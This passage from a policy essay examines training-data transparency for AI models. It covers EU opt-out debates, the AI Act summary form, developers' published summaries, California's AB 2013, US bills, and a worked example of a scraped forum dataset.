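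Developers mostly defend the opt-out against something stricter. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that licensing every item would be a major barrier to AI development, and that copyright still protects creators when a model's output copies their work. Biga is unusually frank that "balance" is the wrong word for the choice, since easier access to data always means less for its owners. The brief also calls for standardised formats and clear criteria for a valid reservation. Authors want these too, so the lack of a list from the Commission has hurt both sides.

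They disagree about what should go on it. Wham (2026), writing in *Copyright & AI* on a technology industry association's blog, warns that mandating ineffective opt-out mechanisms would make AI development harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards. The worry is reasonable for formats that few crawlers can read, but international standards take years, and developers keep training in the meantime.

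*Key Issues* (2026), the reply to the autumn consultation from the licensing organisation Creative Commons, criticises the lack of a standard and crawlers' failure to respect tools such as robots.txt. It proposes an EU standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry that recorded works, and not just websites, could solve the problem of copied pages, because a developer could check a text against it wherever its crawler found the text. It would suit publishers with catalogues and staff much better than people who post on forums. Ines would have to register her own post, and she would probably have no reason to think of doing so until after a developer had used the post.

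## Disclosure laws: what developers must say about their sources

Szpunar suggests that authors who want to know whether a developer respected their opt-out can consult its training-data summary. Its usefulness depends on what developers must include. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

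The Commission wants the summary to help copyright holders enforce their rights and to support people's rights over their personal data. But the Act's preamble calls for a document that is "generally comprehensive" and not technically detailed, so developers don't have to list individual works. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will not check whether a developer used any particular work.

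Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the day they release a model. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably find the information. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, up to the same maximum as for breaching the duty to obey opt-outs.

### The form, field by field

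| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Size and dates | One of three ranges for each type of content, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text, and the latest collection date | How much came from each source |
| Public datasets | The name of, and a link to, any dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type | The names of smaller ones |
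| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video | Who licensed them, and on what terms |
| Other private datasets | Their names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | The supplier, and how the supplier got the data |
| Crawled and scraped data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site, and the largest 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
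| User data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | Which pages those models rewrote |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or examples written by contractors | Details of each source |
| Processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Its internal methods |

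How much a developer must disclose about data gathered through home connections depends largely on whether it reports the data as crawled or as a private dataset. If the developer scraped the data, or someone scraped it on the developer's behalf, it counts as crawled, and the developer must describe how the crawler treated robots.txt, paywalls and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to stop bots). Smaller companies list only the largest 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A collection that a vendor had already assembled for sale counts as a private dataset, for which a sentence or two is enough.

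The European Commission says it asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders signed the licences and so already know about them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a scraped collection, because the people whose pages are in it had no part in selling it. The only remaining justification for asking little about those datasets is the protection of trade secrets.

The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the published list. The carers' forum could ask, but a developer may decline to answer. The form also excludes pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the developer also uses them to train the model.

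The think tank Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed for size and composition. The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, and the top range has no upper limit.

### What developers have published

For the first year, the largest developers published almost nothing. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found four summaries and one similar document, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised Google for including only a short passage on training data in Gemini 3 Pro's documentation. Developers published more as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*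 (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin and their collaborators, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still needed one. It grades the summaries using a method devised by Blankvoort and colleagues, which breaks the summary form into 242 questions and scores each answer for transparency or usefulness. The method treats the form's optional boxes as mandatory, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean a developer broke the law.

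OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September, the day before the model's release. The Lab gave it C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, but it does name Common Crawl as a source and, for synthetic data, three of OpenAI's earlier models. It also states that OpenAI applies sites' refusals of GPTBot to public web datasets, so a site that blocks GPTBot has some protection even when Common Crawl has archived its pages.

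The answers about crawling are less informative. Where the form requires a list of domains, OpenAI gives categories, such as legal and government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It names only one crawler, GPTBot, but says collection began in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed and ten years before it announced GPTBot. Some other party or crawler must have gathered the earlier material, and readers cannot find out which.

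OpenAI confirms that it obtained private datasets of text, images, video and audio from third parties without a licence from the rights holders. It describes them in two sentences, which mention "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and compliance with applicable laws. This description would fit both recordings that OpenAI commissioned from a studio and a forum archive scraped through people's televisions. The form also has space for developers to describe the opt-outs their suppliers honoured, but OpenAI's answer covers only its own crawler. Anthropic's *Model training notice* similarly lists purchased datasets and non-public datasets from businesses among the company's sources.

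Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, is at the other end of the scale, with grades of A and A+. Its developers filled in every field and marked the ones that didn't apply, apparently including those for private and crawled data. A reader can look up the public datasets they name and search them for a particular site. Bria AI, whose image model uses only licensed pictures, also scored well. But both had an easy task, because the form requires little from developers that neither scrape nor buy scraped data, so their grades don't show that it would work for developers that do.

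Microsoft's Phi-4 has a document that resembles the form, although Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as the legal summary. The document got a D and an F. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab reviewed 39 public summaries of training data and found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most developers who used Common Crawl also did not identify the version (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Common Crawl publishes a new archive every few weeks or months, and anyone can search it. If developers named the versions they used, people could check whether their own posts were in them.

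Some of the vagueness may come from the rules. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the domain list as soon as the form appeared. Still, it is hard to read the instruction as allowing a list with no domains.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had published no summary. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may work better than the form for bought data, since an employee who handled the purchase knows the supplier's name.

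### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected it, how the developer cleaned it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

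On paper, California's question about who owns the datasets goes further than the EU form, which lets a developer leave out a private supplier's name. But California's law has no standard form, requires no list of domains, and sets no penalty of its own. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes the early postings as broad and vague. OpenAI's posting refers to publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr objects that it does not explicitly state whether OpenAI used a given copyright holder's work, or whether the data includes private information.

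xAI sued to stop the law. It argues that the disclosures would give away trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and that they are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. A federal court in California ruled against it in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The speech argument could have effects beyond California, because the First Amendment would limit a federal disclosure law in the same way.

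### Bills in Congress

The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in July 2025, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work. An owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could have a court clerk issue a subpoena for the relevant records. If the developer refused to hand them over, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. A House version followed in January 2026.

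The second approach is registration. Adam Schiff's Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, proposed in the House in 2024, would have required developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. Schiff, by then a senator, introduced a similar bill, the CLEAR Act, with John Curtis in February 2026.

The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act were in committee in early 2026. Each will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

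The subpoena would help Ines more than a summary because she could ask about her own post. But she would need some reason to suspect a particular developer, and the developer could only hand over records it had. Its files may list her post under the address of a site that copied it, or contain only a version rewritten as a question and answer.

### The form filled in

Suppose the vendor that copied Ines's post sells a collection of 120 million pages, or 72 billion tokens, from 20,000 forums and blogs, 6,000 of which had refused AI crawlers. As in the earlier example, the proxy company Alder carried the requests and passed about 37 million of them to Birch. A developer buys the collection, has a model rewrite half of it, and trains on 12 trillion tokens in all. The developer then fills in the EU form honestly.

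| Field | What the developer writes | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | This collection makes up 0.6% of the total |
| Other private datasets | "Online discussions in several European languages, including personal data and copyright-protected text" | The vendor's name, the 20,000 sites, and the use of home connections |
| Crawled data | The name, behaviour and main domains of its own crawler | Anything about the vendor's scraper |
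| Synthetic data | Text, with the name of the rewriting model | That the model rewrote people's forum posts |
| Opt-outs | "Our crawler obeys robots.txt, and our suppliers undertake to comply with the law" | That 6,000 of the sites had refused |

The disclosure form has no field for the households that relayed the requests. Ines also would not learn from it that the developer has a copy of a post she deleted in September.

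The developer might leave the AI rewriting out of its disclosure. The synthetic-data section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and a developer could argue, though weakly, that tidying up forum posts is cleaning. The Commission's examples are additions such as image descriptions, whereas here the model trains directly on another model's output. Outsiders would not know about the rewriting and so could not challenge its omission.

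The developer would have to disclose much more on the form if it had hired the vendor to do the crawl. Because the vendor would then have been scraping on its behalf, the developer would have to describe how the scraper treated robots.txt and include the sites it scraped when working out the largest 10% of domains. An active forum could well be among those domains, since most websites are tiny. A developer that wants to disclose less therefore has a reason to buy ready-made collections.

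### A fuller record

For each page, the vendor could have kept a record like this:

```
Page:            carers' forum, thread 5512
Fetched:         10 June 2025, 14:05 UTC
robots.txt:      copy saved that day; refuses AI crawlers
Name given:      Chrome (actually a scraper)
Method:          residential proxy
Suppliers:       Alder, then Birch
Device consent:  no evidence
Later changes:   rewritten as question and answer, December 2025
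```

With this record, a buyer could drop the page because the forum had refused, or because nobody could show that the device's owner had agreed. The developer would also have to revisit the page before training to find out about the deletion.

Existing standards, including Common Crawl's fuller archive format and the Data & Trust Alliance's fields, cover most of these lines. Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, has optional fields for a dataset's collection method and dates, and web scraping is one of the listed methods. Timnit Gebru and colleagues' *Datasheets for Datasets*, an influential 2018 proposal, includes questions about who took part in the collection, how they were paid, and whether the people in the data consented. A vendor that fully answered the first two questions would have to mention the households.

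Like the Alliance's standards, neither has a dedicated field for device consent. A proxy company could supply evidence of consent without identifying the household by giving each device a random number and keeping the dated acceptance and the wording of the consent screen for an auditor. It would have no such evidence for Birch's TV boxes, and the buyer would see the blank as a warning. These formats are also voluntary and record whatever the supplier enters. A proof of retrieval like the one Grass promises could show which page was retrieved and when, but not that anyone consented. Creative Commons has asked the Commission to develop best practices for the EU form and for identifying bots, with safeguards for privacy.

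Developers and vendors have three main objections. The first is cost. Storage would cost little, since at 300 bytes a page, records for 120 million pages take up 36 gigabytes, less than 0.4% of the 10 terabytes the vendor downloaded. Getting honest answers from a chain of suppliers would cost more, and small developers would find it hardest to afford.

The second objection, trade secrecy, is stronger. A vendor's list of sites is a large part of what it sells, and a competitor could quickly copy a published list. This is a good reason to keep the full record off the web, but not to withhold it from the buyer or a regulator. The AI Office can already demand information from developers, though a confidential record would achieve little if nobody there examined it.

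The third is exposure to lawsuits, which probably explains most of the silence. Orr notes that copyright litigation has given developers a reason to be secretive about their data. A file showing that the forum had refused on 1 May, and that the developer trained on its pages anyway, would help a plaintiff prove wilful infringement, which carries the highest damages. A competitor that kept no records would be harder to sue. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by treating missing records as evidence against the developer, as the TRAIN Act would when a developer ignored a subpoena. Judge Alsup did something similar when he held the gaps in Anthropic's account of its library against the company.

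Orr doubts that longer lists would bring accountability, because a description written afterwards makes a series of improvised decisions look like a tidy procedure. Developers do not explain, for example, how their crawlers choose which pages to collect or why they consider a bought dataset suitable. The record for thread 5512 is similarly limited. It shows that the scraper used a household's connection to reach a forum that had refused, but not who at the vendor decided to do that or whether anyone there objected.
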